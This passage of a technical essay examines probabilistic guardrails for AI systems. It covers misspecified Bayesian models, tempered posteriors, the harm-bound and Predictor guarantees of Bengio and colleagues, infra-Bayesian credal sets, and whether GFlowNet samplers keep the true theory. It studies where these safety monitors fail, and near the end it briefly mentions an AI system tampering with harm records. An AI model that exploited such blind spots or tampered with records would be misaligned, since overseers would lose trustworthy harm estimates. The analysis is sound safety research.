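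Robert Berk studied this behaviour in 1966, and Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart extended the theory to infinite-dimensional models in 2006. Statisticians call the theories that the posterior settles on *pseudo-true*. In *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), Sun, Nicholls and Lee cite both works and warn that these theories need not be meaningful or stable solutions.

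This is the adapted convergence result for i.i.d. data that Bengio and colleagues mention in the paper on the harm bound. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of closest theories, then

$$P(\mathcal{T}\mid Z_{1:t}) \to 1$$

The result concerns only convergence, and the harm bound built on it becomes weaker. If $\mathcal{T}$ contains a single theory, the proof of Proposition 3.3 works with that theory in place of the true one. The cautious estimate is then eventually at least as high as the harm probability under the closest theory. If heads means harm, the harm probability under that theory is 0.5, while the real probability is 0.6.

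Even this can fail if several theories tie for closest. With a fair coin and only the two biased theories, the posterior swings between them, as described earlier. When it strongly favours the theory that heads comes up a quarter of the time, the rule gives a harm probability of 0.25, half the true value, even though the posterior is entirely on $\mathcal{T}$, as the adapted result requires.

### Tempering the update

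Misspecification also removes the floor under the posterior that the bound for dependent data relies on. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and a learner divides its belief equally between the fair coin and the coin biased towards heads. Its average forecast is 0.625, which is closer to the truth than either coin's own forecast. The inverse of the posterior on the fair coin then has an expected multiplier of

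$$0.6\times\frac{0.625}{0.5} + 0.4\times\frac{0.375}{0.5} = 1.05$$

It rises by 5 percent on average at the next toss, so it is no longer a supermartingale and Ville's inequality does not apply.

With three coins this does no lasting damage, because the log odds still drift towards the fair coin. In an infinite class, there may always be another mixture of wrong theories that forecasts better than the best single theory, and the posterior can keep moving to such mixtures. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that Bayesian inference can be inconsistent for misspecified linear models, and proposed a fix.

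The repair belongs to a family of methods called *generalized Bayes*, which replace the likelihood in Bayes' rule with another measure of how well a theory fits. The simplest version raises the likelihood to a power $\beta$:

$$P_\beta(\tau\mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)^{\beta}$$

The result is the *power posterior*, or tempered posterior. It equals the ordinary posterior when $\beta = 1$ and approaches the prior as $\beta$ approaches zero. A $\beta$ below one makes the learner respond less to each observation.

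In the coin example, tempering restores the floor. With $\beta = 0.2$, the expected multiplier becomes the average of $(P_\tau(z)/P_{\text{fair}}(z))^{0.2}$ over theories and outcomes, which is 0.9995. For this coin, any $\beta$ up to about 0.24 keeps the multiplier at or below one, however the learner divides its belief among the three theories. Ville's inequality then guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the tempered posterior of the closest theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight. The learner needs more data, however, because the log odds move only a fifth as fast. If the class does contain the truth, the floor holds for every $\beta$ between zero and one, so choosing a small $\beta$ only slows learning.

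$\beta$ is hard to choose. If the coin lands heads 62 percent of the time instead of 60, the fair coin is still the closest theory, but $\beta$ now has to be below about 0.08. The safe value depends on the true distribution, and a designer who knew that distribution would not need the repair. Statisticians have methods for calibrating $\beta$, but Sun and colleagues leave to future work how to choose it in a principled way under misspecification.

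Earlier methods for sampling from the power posterior had to run a slow sampler again for every dataset and every value of $\beta$. Sun and colleagues speed this up by training one network that takes both the data and $\beta$ as input and returns samples in one pass. They offer two ways to train it. One generates new pairs of parameters and data that follow the tempered distribution. The other reuses ordinary simulations, weighting each in proportion to the likelihood raised to the power $\beta - 1$. On four standard benchmarks, the network's samples were competitive with those of the slow samplers over a wide range of $\beta$, though accuracy fell on harder problems and at extreme values of $\beta$.

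Sun and colleagues also applied the reweighting method to real recordings of nerve cells, for which the standard simulator is imperfect. They trained the network on 10,000 simulations with eight unknown parameters. The estimates changed little between $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2$, and simulations based on $\beta = 0.1$ resembled the real voltage traces in three selected recordings. Nobody knows the true parameters of those cells, so the resemblance shows only that the method gives plausible results. A network can reduce the computation that tempering requires, but Sun and colleagues point out that reweighting cannot recover anything the original simulations never covered, which limits its protection against severe misspecification.

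### Why average closeness does not bound harm

Tempering helps a learner find the closest theory. That theory can still be badly wrong about danger, because KL divergence is an average over everything the learner observes. Suppose a dangerous context comes up once per million observations, and the true probability of harm in it is 0.5. A theory that gives 0.001 instead has a divergence of 2.76 nats in that context. Averaged over all observations, the cost is

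$$10^{-6}\times\left(0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.001}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.999}\right)\approx 2.8\times10^{-6}\ \text{nats}$$

A tiny error about something common costs more. Suppose that every other observation is the toss of a fair coin, and that the class contains two theories:

| Theory | Heads in ordinary tosses (truth: 0.5) | Harm in the rare context (truth: 0.5) | Average cost per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
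| A | 0.5 | 0.001 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| B | 0.502 | 0.5 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Theory A is closer to the truth, so the posterior converges on it. After a hundred million observations, A leads by about 520 nats on average. By then the dangerous context has come up about a hundred times and led to harm in about fifty of them. Despite having observed these harms, the learner becomes certain of theory A, which puts the risk at one in a thousand. Taking the worst credible theory doesn't help, because any practical credible set excludes theory B by then. Tempering doesn't help either, because it slows convergence without changing which theory is closest.

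More generally, if a theory's average divergence from the truth is $d$, its divergence within a context of frequency $f$ can be as large as $d/f$. To rule out an error like theory A's, a designer would have to know that $d$ is below 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. An agent that chooses its own actions may also enter the dangerous context far more often than once in a million steps, in which case the average over past data gives that context too little weight.

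Generalized Bayes offers a remedy, because its measure of fit can give some errors more weight than others. If each observation from the dangerous context counted a thousand times, theory A's loss would rise to about 2.8 × 10⁻³ and the posterior would converge on B. The remedy works well for rare hazards that people already recognize, since someone has to know beforehand which contexts are dangerous and the data must include some of them.

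Instead of realizability, we then have to assume that the theory closest on average is also accurate about harm wherever harm is possible. In common contexts this is easier to check than realizability, because people can compare forecasts with observed frequencies without knowing the true theory. But a test set would need about three million observations to have a 95 percent chance of including the dangerous context above at least once.

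### Safety measured against the posterior

In their 2026 paper on the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues change the standard of comparison instead. They judge a trained network $Q$ by the exact posterior $P_n$ for a dataset of $n$ items. Training must minimize an objective $J$ for which

$$J(P_n)=0,\qquad J(Q)>0\ \text{ for every } Q\neq P_n$$

No other way of answering the queries reaches zero, so any remaining gap is amortization error, which Bengio expects more computing power to reduce.

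They define danger in the same terms. The guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log odds of a harmful event $H$ by more than a set amount. To assess the whole deployment, they compare the guarded system with one that never releases anything:

$$a_H(Q)=\Big[\operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid \text{guarded } Q)-\operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid\text{no releases})\Big]_+$$

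Here logit means log odds, and the bracket replaces negative values with zero. If deployment raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002, $a_H$ is about 0.69. A Predictor counts as dangerous if $a_H$ exceeds a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$ that the designers choose. To avoid infinite values, the definition first raises any probability below a small constant to that constant. If the constant were one in a thousand, an increase in risk from one in a million to one in a thousand would count as no increase, so the constant has to be well below any risk that matters.

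*Guardrail adequacy* is the condition $a_H(P_n)\le A_{\text{safe}}$, which means that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the whole deployment within the limit. Checking each answer separately does not guarantee this. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the log odds of harm by less than 0.02, and a thousand answers raise them by 0.01 each. If the effects add up, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, and a risk of one in a million becomes 2 percent. One solution is to set a budget for the total increase in log odds and divide it among the answers. If a thousand answers shared a budget of 0.69 equally, each could raise the log odds by only about 0.0007. Bengio and colleagues suggest such budgets, but a concrete design would first have to establish how the effects of separate answers combine.

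An appendix to the paper shows that, given adequacy and enough computing power, the Predictor approaches $P_n$, its guardrail approaches the ideal one, and the deployed system's risk ends up within $A_{\text{safe}}$. The result relies on convergence that applies to all but a vanishing share of the queries that come up in use. Rare contexts are therefore a problem here too, because at any finite stage of training some rare queries may still get confidently wrong answers, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

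### Theorem 5.26

The limit result leaves open what happens earlier, when training might pass through a dangerous Predictor on its way to a safe one. The main theorem addresses this by sorting Predictors into narrow bands according to their value of $J$. Two quantities then matter:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks come from random initialization.
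- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

At every training step $t$,

$$\Pr(Q_t\text{ is dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

Within each band, the initial share of dangerous Predictors is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$, and training multiplies that share by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. The final share is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$ in every band, and so is the average over the bands. For example, if one in a billion random Predictors in each band were dangerous and training multiplied the share by at most a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The general bound is easy to prove, but it is hard to show that $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$ is small.

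Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and harm requires it to misjudge 100 conversation turns with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 mistakes would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

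The figure depends almost entirely on the errors being independent, though. Suppose one Predictor in a hundred underestimates how vulnerable lonely users are, and this error makes it misjudge all 10,000 turns. The share of dangerous Predictors is then 10⁻². Networks learn general patterns, so shared causes seem more likely than thousands of separate errors. The paper's appendix includes a geometric version of this caveat, which is that dangerous Predictors can become far more common if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the objective barely changes.

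The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that the training objective does not reward a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Training would therefore favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, if they happened to share features that affect training, such as the size of the gradients. This is a good argument against expecting a network to acquire hidden goals from its reward. It is weaker against ordinary bias in learning, which could favour the same mistaken generalization in most runs even if the network had no goals.

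Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could search a band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but Bengio and colleagues note that finding none would not confirm it. The shares in the bands where training ends up are also very hard to estimate by sampling, because random initialization almost never produces networks with such a low loss.

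### What the posterior has to recognize

The theorem does not use Requirement 3.11, the assumption that some causal model is correct. It holds even if every theory in the class is wrong, because $P_n$ is both the training target and the distribution used to assess danger. Suppose the exact posterior gives a harm probability of 0.001 whether or not the system releases its answers, while the true probability with releases is 0.5. Then $a_H$ is zero, and the Predictor counts as safe.

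Bengio and colleagues say that whether the posterior adequately recognizes the relevant hazards is a "separate, credible question not settled by our theorems". They also exclude harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, and harm from a prior or dataset that someone has engineered to produce a harmful posterior.

A short calculation shows what would connect their guarantee to the world. Let $k_1$ be the amount by which the posterior understates the true log odds of harm for the guarded system, and $k_0$ the amount by which it overstates them for a system that releases nothing. Then

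$$\text{true increase in log odds}\le a_H(Q)+k_1+k_0$$

In the example, $k_1$ is about 6.9, so the guarantee allows the odds of harm to grow about a thousandfold. The guarantee is useful only if both errors are small.

Hazard recognition, in this sense, replaces realizability. It is weaker in one way, because a posterior over only wrong theories can still give the right log odds for these two queries. But it has to hold for the data at hand, whereas realizability may help only with far more data. In the earlier example of a machine that fails in extreme cold, the class contains the true theory, but the posterior still misses the hazard.

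It is also easier to state than to check. Whether a system recognizes a particular hazard is a much clearer question than whether some program correctly describes everything. People can compare the system's answers with records for frequent, minor harms, but checking its answers about a catastrophe would require the true probability of an event that has never happened. Even guardrail adequacy is hard to check, because it refers to the exact posterior, and the only estimates of that posterior come from the network under test.

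The strongest argument for this approach is that it separates two problems people often confuse. A system may fail to report what the evidence supports, or the evidence and prior may support the wrong conclusion. The 2026 paper addresses the first problem. Even when the posterior is mistaken, an honest report of it at least gives people something stable to examine.

### Theories that leave something out

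Another approach is to drop the requirement that each theory describe everything. Bengio and colleagues, in the open problems at the end of the harm-bound paper, suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. Such bounds might remove the need for a prior that puts positive weight on one complete and correct model.

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had already developed a theory along these lines, called *infra-Bayesianism*. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described it as a mathematical framework for handling non-realizability in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its actions. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a solution to misspecified priors. A later introduction, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*,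 calls the non-realizable setting the most realistic one because the world is so computationally complex.

In the simplest form, a hypothesis is a *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets. A hypothesis is true if the real distribution is in the set. For example, a hypothesis might be that a machine fails with a probability of at most 0.001 above freezing, with no constraint on its behaviour below freezing.

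Credal sets deal with some of the earlier failures. The causal models of the 2026 framework could only approximate a die's probability of one third, but a credal set can include every probability between the two nearest values those models allow. With twenty random bits, those values are about one millionth apart.

An agent with such beliefs chooses the action with the best worst case. The value it can count on under a set $C$ is

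$$V(C)=\max_a\min_{p\in C}\mathbb{E}_p[r(a)]$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward for action $a$. Suppose the reward is 1 if no harm occurs and 0 otherwise. Arm A causes harm with a probability somewhere between 0 and 0.3, and arm B with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2. The worst case is 0.7 for A and 0.8 for B, so the agent prefers B, even though A may in fact be harmless.

The agent does not know at first which set is the true one. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proves upper bounds on its *regret*, the amount by which its total expected reward over $N$ rounds falls short of $N\,V(C^*)$, where $C^*$ is the true set. In one special case, the bound grows in proportion to the square root of $N$, apart from logarithmic factors, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the bound on the average shortfall per round is about a tenth as large. In the example, the long-run frequency of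 harm would approach 0.2 or less, however the real probabilities vary within their ranges.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains why such a result is possible. The learner competes only with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is easier than matching the best hypothesis in hindsight. A wide set guarantees only a low value, so the learner has less to achieve.

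### Updating a set of distributions

Learning in environments with a history requires more than a credal set, because updating each distribution separately can make an agent abandon a good plan. Suppose an operator will either vent a tank or shut it down if an alarm sounds. If the alarm stays silent, no harm occurs. The set consists of two distributions and their mixtures:

| | Alarm sounds | No harm if the operator vents | No harm if the operator shuts down |
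|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Distribution 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Before the alarm, the plan to vent avoids harm with probability 0.82 under distribution 1 and 0.90 under distribution 2, so its worst case is 0.82. The plan to shut down has a worst case of 0.64, so venting is the better plan. After the alarm, if the operator simply conditions both distributions on it, the worst case is 0 for venting and 0.5 for shutting down, so the operator switches to shutting down.

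Infra-Bayesianism avoids the switch by also keeping, for each distribution, the probability it gave to what happened and the expected value it assigned to the case that did not happen. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) calls the resulting object an *a-measure*, which combines a probabilistic component with an offset. For distribution 1, the component has a scale of 0.9 and the offset is 0.1, so venting still has a value of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82, and the operator keeps to the plan.

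That is sensible for someone who cares about the plan as a whole. A guardrail that judges one action at a time may need a different criterion, because the alarm has already sounded and venting is certain to cause harm under distribution 2. A worst-case evaluation of the whole plan can give little weight to a disaster in one branch if the distribution that predicts the disaster also makes that branch improbable.

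Regret bounds also allow harm during learning. An agent may have to try arm A several times to find out how dangerous it is, and in the exploding bandit one bad trial could end the episode. Kosoy's bounds hold for average performance, and she lists high-probability bounds as future work. Infra-Bayesian results therefore cannot yet replace the harm bound, which is supposed to cover every action from the start.

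### What must still be true of the class

Infra-Bayesianism still requires a weaker form of realizability, in which some hypothesis in the class must contain the true distribution. If vibration can also make the machine fail above freezing, the hypothesis that limits the risk at those temperatures to 0.001 is false, and its guarantee fails in the same way as a Bayesian one. The set of all distributions always contains the true one, but its worst case for any action is certain harm. Designers therefore have to find sets that contain the true distribution but exclude enough others to permit some action.

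This assumption is still easier to examine than the existence of a complete and correct model. An engineer can defend a claim about how a machine behaves above freezing without knowing how it behaves below freezing. Data can refute that claim, and a hypothesis cannot be wrong about what it leaves open. But past data cannot show that a limit will hold under new conditions. The learner also has to find the true set among the others in the class, so the size and shape of the class still affect what the learner can guarantee. Kosoy proves lower bounds on regret which show that this dependence is partly unavoidable.

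These advantages also depend on someone being able to read the hypotheses, and a neural network would make that hard again. Training on log loss does not produce sets either, because it rewards the average forecast. If that average is 0.2, log loss does not favor returning a range from 0.1 to 0.3, and the network cannot learn from log loss alone how wide a range should be.

Implementations are at an early stage. Kosoy's 2024 paper leaves open when her algorithm, or any other with low regret, can run efficiently, and how to extend the results from bandits to reinforcement learning. The 2026 work on reinforcement learning agents implements infra-Bayesian planning, but only in a finite setting. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* describes a related problem in which the learner can learn efficiently if it can call a procedure that finds the best-fitting hypothesis. Training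 a network might approximate that procedure. However, the learner in that problem knows the credal set in advance, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner has to discover it. No neural network yet appears to learn such sets for an open-ended class of theories.

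## Whether a trained sampler keeps the true theory

A guardrail built on a neural network can only use the theories the network produces. The network may fail to produce the true theory even if the class contains it and its exact posterior is high enough for the harm bound. People who define the class through a language treat this failure as approximation error, which more computing power should reduce. A critic can reply that a theory the network never produces might as well be missing from the class.

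GFlowNets are a good test case, because on small problems researchers can compare their output with the exact posterior.

### How a GFlowNet builds a causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. There are 25 possible graphs without cycles over three variables, 29,281 over five and about 4 × 10¹⁸ over ten, so listing them all soon becomes impossible. A GFlowNet starts from a graph with no arrows and at each step either adds an arrow or stops. *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022) combines a GFlowNet with a second approximation for the mechanisms behind the arrows.

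In a small example, a tank's pressure may depend on a valve, a heater, both or neither. The rewards are again prior times likelihood, scaled to add up to 10.

| Graph | Reward | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 1 | 0.1 |
| Valve → pressure | 2 | 0.2 |
| Heater → pressure | 3 | 0.3 |
| Both arrows | 4 | 0.4 |

The network has to turn these rewards into probabilities for single steps. We can picture 10 units of water entering at the empty graph and flowing from graph to graph, so that each finished graph receives as much water as its reward. The graph with both arrows needs 4 units, and half can arrive through each one-arrow graph. Then 1 unit stays at the empty graph, 4 flow to the valve graph (2 stay and 2 pass through), and 5 flow to the heater graph (3 stay and 2 pass through). At the empty graph, the network should therefore stop with probability 0.1, add the valve arrow with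 probability 0.4, and add the heater arrow with probability 0.5.

*Trajectory balance*, a widely used training condition, applies this idea to one path at a time. Let $\sigma$ be a path that ends in the graph $\tau$, and let $P_F(\sigma)$ be the probability that the network follows it. A backward rule takes finished graphs apart again, and $P_B(\sigma\mid\tau)$ is the probability that it retraces $\sigma$. With $R$ for the reward and $\hat Z$ for the network's estimate of the total reward, the condition is

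$$\hat Z\,P_F(\sigma) = R(\tau)\,P_B(\sigma\mid\tau)$$

For the path that adds the valve arrow, then the heater arrow, then stops, the left side is 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 and the right side is 4 × 0.5 = 2. During training, the network samples paths, and the loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides.

If the two sides are equal on every path, the network samples exactly from the posterior. For a given graph, the backward probabilities of all the paths leading to it sum to one, so adding up the equation over those paths gives $\hat Z\,Q(\tau) = R(\tau)$, where $Q(\tau)$ is the probability that the network produces $\tau$. Adding up over all graphs then shows that $\hat Z$ is the sum of the rewards, the denominator in Bayes' rule, so $Q(\tau)$ is the exact posterior. The same steps work with small errors. If the logarithm of the ratio stays within $\eta$ of zero on every path,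 the network produces each graph with at least $e^{-2\eta}$ times its exact posterior probability. With $\eta = 0.1$, each graph's probability is at most about 18 percent below the exact value.

But training only checks the condition on paths the network samples. Suppose the network never adds the heater arrow. It stops at once with probability 1/3, adds the valve arrow and then stops with probability 2/3, and estimates the total reward as 3. Both paths satisfy the condition, since 3 × 1/3 = 1 and 3 × 2/3 = 2. The loss on these samples is zero, yet the network never produces the two graphs with a heater arrow, which have 70 percent of the posterior. *Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds in general. A network with zero loss on its own samples reproduces the rewards of the objects it can produce and gives all other objects zero probability.

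Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) note in *Mixture of GFlowNets* that real networks of this kind never give a step a probability of exactly zero, but this makes little difference here. If the network adds the heater arrow with a probability of one in a billion whenever it can, the paths with that arrow violate the condition by a factor of at least a billion. But those paths are so rare that the average loss on the network's own samples is still below one millionth.

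### What the harm bound needs from a sampler

Let $Q_t(i)$ be the probability that the sampler gives theory $i$ after $t$ observations. Suppose that at every time it gives the true theory at least a fixed fraction of its exact posterior:

$$Q_t(i^*) \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\,P(i^*\mid Z_{1:t})$$

By Proposition 4.2, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the exact posterior on the truth never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$, so $Q_t(i^*)$ never falls below $e^{-\varepsilon}\delta P(i^*)$. Now build the credible set from $Q_t$ instead of the exact posterior. As before, every theory with a probability of at least $\alpha$ is in the set. The true theory therefore stays in, and the harm bound still holds, if

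$$\alpha < e^{-\varepsilon}\,\delta\,P(i^*)$$

In the exploding bandit, a sampler that halves the true theory's posterior lowers the limit on $\alpha$ from 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. If it divides the posterior by a thousand, the limit is 4.9 × 10⁻⁸. In both cases the guardrail becomes more cautious. If the sampler assigns the true theory zero posterior probability, no positive $\alpha$ works.

The condition only sets a minimum on the weight the sampler gives the true theory. If that minimum is met, extra weight on a false theory only makes the system more cautious. But nobody knows which theory is true, so the designer needs the condition to hold for every theory that might be true.

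Researchers usually measure a sampler's error by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of theories. A small total variation does not guarantee the harm bound. An error of 0.01 is about 200 times the smallest posterior that the bandit's bound has to preserve, so a sampler with that error could have dropped the true theory entirely. By contrast, a sampler that moves a tenth of every theory's probability to one far-fetched theory has an error of about 0.1, but the bound still holds with $\alpha$ only 10 percent lower.

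Even an exact sampler has to draw the true theory before the guardrail can use it. If a theory has a probability of 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, it takes about 61,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of drawing it at least once. Listing the bandit's 1,024 vectors would be far quicker. With a prior of $2^{-L}$, a true theory of 20 bits could take 63 million samples, and one of 100 bits about 8 × 10³¹. These are worst cases, because the true theory's posterior probability usually stays well above the guaranteed minimum.

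If people can compute the reward, prior times likelihood, for any single theory, they can rank the sampled theories by reward and ignore the sampler's own probabilities. Missing a false theory then cannot push the true one out of the credible set, because it can only reduce the combined weight of the theories ranked above the truth. So $\alpha$ can stay just below $\delta P(i^*)$, and the sampler only has to produce the true theory once. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ remains, but it now multiplies the number of samples needed.

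Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for the cautious theory more directly, by having a network sample at a low or gradually falling temperature. This concentrates the samples on the theories that score highest on the search criterion, such as a high posterior combined with a high probability of harm. It could greatly reduce the number of samples needed, but only if the network has learned where such theories are.

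### Errors measured on small problems

In 2022, Tristan Deleu and colleagues published a GFlowNet method for Bayesian inference over causal graphs. In 2023, they published another that infers the graph and its parameters together. Bengio and colleagues cite both as evidence that networks can estimate the posteriors they need.

*When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) reports the exact total variation between trained GFlowNets and their targets on tasks small enough to compute it. In one comparison it was roughly 0.02 to 0.04 for networks that built sets and 0.1 to 0.2 for networks that built sequences. These objects were not causal theories, but the figures give a sense of scale. An error of 0.02 is about 400 times the posterior that matters in the bandit. The networks had not necessarily dropped anything, since the error could be spread thinly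 over many objects.

Where an error occurs along a path also matters. da Silva and colleagues show that too much flow into an early branch can do more damage than the same excess near the end, because it affects everything built from that branch. The same applies to too little flow. A network that rarely adds an arrow at the start, and can seldom add it later, underweights every theory that contains the arrow.

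Most researchers cannot compute the total variation for their problems, so they use indirect measures, which can mislead. One popular score compares the average reward of a network's samples with the average under the target distribution and caps the result at 100 percent, so a sampler that keeps only the best few theories scores 100 percent. da Silva and colleagues tested two GFlowNet variants that provably sample from the wrong distribution, and both scored 100 percent on sets and on bags, which are sets that allow repeats. A standard GFlowNet scored 94 percent on sets and 81 percent on bags, although it had learned the right distribution much better.

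They propose a better test that takes many small groups of objects, compares the network's relative probabilities within each group with the relative rewards, and averages the differences. The average is zero only if the network samples correctly. Its rank correlation with the total variation was 0.99 on sets and 0.90 on sequences, and it was up to a thousand times faster to compute. But in their implementation the groups come from sampled paths, so a theory that the sampler almost never reaches almost never affects the result.

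If someone can write down a theory $\tau$, there is a more direct way to check whether the sampler keeps it. The backward rule samples many paths $\sigma$ that take the theory apart, and the average of $P_F(\sigma)/P_B(\sigma\mid\tau)$ over those paths estimates the probability that the network produces $\tau$. Engineers could use this to check whether a sampler keeps known hazards, but not hazards that nobody has thought of.

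Some errors come from the design of the network and remain after any amount of training. Graph neural networks, which many GFlowNets use, describe each node by its neighbourhood. If two possible new links have identical descriptions, the network must give them the same probability, even if they lead to graphs with very different rewards. da Silva and colleagues built cases with eight nodes in which one link led to a reward of 0.1 and the other to 0.9. The standard network gave each link a probability of one half throughout training, so the better graph got 56 percent of the probability it should have had. A theory that lost this much at ten steps in a row would keep about 0.3 percent. Giving the network the graph that each link would produce solved the problem in these cases. *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) proves that adding random features to the nodes lets such networks come arbitrarily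 close to any target distribution, with high probability. The proof covers only what the networks can represent, and training may still not find the right weights.

### What low loss guarantees

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, work out how much a low average loss guarantees. For trajectory balance, their result implies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\parallel P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\parallel Q)\;\le\;2\sqrt{2\,C\,L}$$

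where $P$ is the exact posterior, $Q$ is the sampler's distribution, and $L$ is half the average squared log ratio on the training paths. The coverage factor $C$ is at least one, and it is large when training rarely samples the paths on which the forward and backward probabilities disagree. If training never samples such a path, $C$ is infinite and the bound carries no information.

For the bandit, if a sampler gives a theory with posterior 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ only a tenth of that probability, the left side of the bound can be as small as about 10⁻⁴. The bound can then rule out this error only if $L$ is below about 10⁻⁹, even with perfect coverage.

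Hu and colleagues also prove that, under several conditions, longer training brings the sampler closer to the target. Their upper bound on the expected error shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of training steps, down to a level set by what the network can represent. This result is good theoretical support for Bengio's view that more computing power reduces approximation error, although at this rate a hundredfold reduction takes ten thousand times as many steps. One of the conditions is that training keeps covering the paths on which the sampler is wrong, and they acknowledge that this still needs checking for neural networks in practice.

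### Theories that training rarely visits

Coverage tends to fail because a GFlowNet usually generates much of its own training data. Dall'Antonia and colleagues split the average loss into one part from objects that are easy to reach and another from objects that are hard to reach. The network fits the easy objects first, and their part of the loss goes to zero. The other part is weighted by how often training visits the hard objects, so if one path in a million leads to them, even a huge error there barely affects training. The network also visits the easy objects more often as it learns to produce them.

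Drawing more samples from the same network can recover a theory it rarely generates, but this takes a lot of computation. If a theory needs four steps that the network takes with probability 0.01 each, it appears about once in 100 million paths. Each additional step with that probability multiplies the expected number of paths needed by 100.

Younis and colleagues tried to make better use of computing power by training many different GFlowNets. A separate classifier network divides the objects among them, and each GFlowNet trains on a reward that favours its own share. They tested this with 64 GFlowNets on a genetic design problem with 1,024 optimal solutions. Their best method found 39 percent of the optima. Uncoordinated GFlowNets found 31 percent, and GFlowNets that shared all their updates, thus acting like one network with very large batches, found 20 percent.

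So even the best method missed 61 percent of the objects with the highest rewards. In a guardrail, the true theory may have a low posterior, in which case training would teach the network less about it. The percentages also count an optimum as found if any of the networks found it during training, which is an easier test than sampling each optimum at the right rate.

The same team ran grid experiments with the total number of samples fixed. Coordination mattered most on two landscapes where the optima follow hidden rules. As the number of networks grew, the other two methods found up to ten times fewer optima there, while the number found by the best method stayed steady. On a landscape with a few isolated optima, adding networks helped none of the methods. Whether more computing power brings a sampler closer to the posterior therefore depends on how the designers use that power.

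Dall'Antonia and colleagues train networks one after another, each on the reward that the earlier ones have missed. In the tank example, the first network covers the empty graph and the valve graph, with a total reward of 3. The second trains on the remaining 7 units, 3 for the heater graph and 4 for the graph with both arrows. If it succeeds, sampling from the first network 30 percent of the time and the second 70 percent gives the exact posterior. The second network gets no reward for graphs that the first one covers, which makes the heater graph easier to find, but it still has to reach that graph at least once.

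Other remedies change how a single network explores. In *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026) added an adjustable balance between the forward and backward parts of the objective and found up to ten times as many high-reward regions. Taking occasional random steps can be less effective. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives an example in which a network trained this way keeps sampling a region it already fits well and misrepresents others. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) derives a required number of samples that grows in proportion to the divergence between the training distribution and the target, so the worst-covered targets need the most data.

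The best reply to these worries is that a network does not need to visit every theory, because it can generalize. It could not visit all 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs, but if it has learned what the valve arrow adds to the reward in many graphs, it can estimate the arrow's effect in a new one. Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, found that the functions GFlowNets learn have structure that helps them generalize. But they also found that the networks are sensitive to training on data they did not generate themselves, and many exploration methods rely on such data. Generalization also works best for theories that resemble others, and a theory may be important because of the one part that does not fit the pattern, such as a machine failing only in extreme cold.

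A sampler can even drop the true theory without forecasting any worse. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories that differ only in whether the harm variable equals 1 when harm has occurred or when someone has recorded harm. While the recording works, both fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors. If the correct theory takes ten more bits to state, an exact sampler choosing between them would pick it about once in a thousand draws. A network that never produced the correct theory would forecast every record just as accurately until an AI system tampered with the records.

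### When a language model computes the reward

In all these examples, the reward is a fixed calculation that people can check for any single object. No formula gives the likelihood of the data under a natural-language theory such as "the valve sticks in cold weather", but a language model can assign one. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Edward Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies GFlowNet training to posteriors that a language model defines. Bengio and colleagues consider such work useful when a pretrained model holds the prior knowledge.

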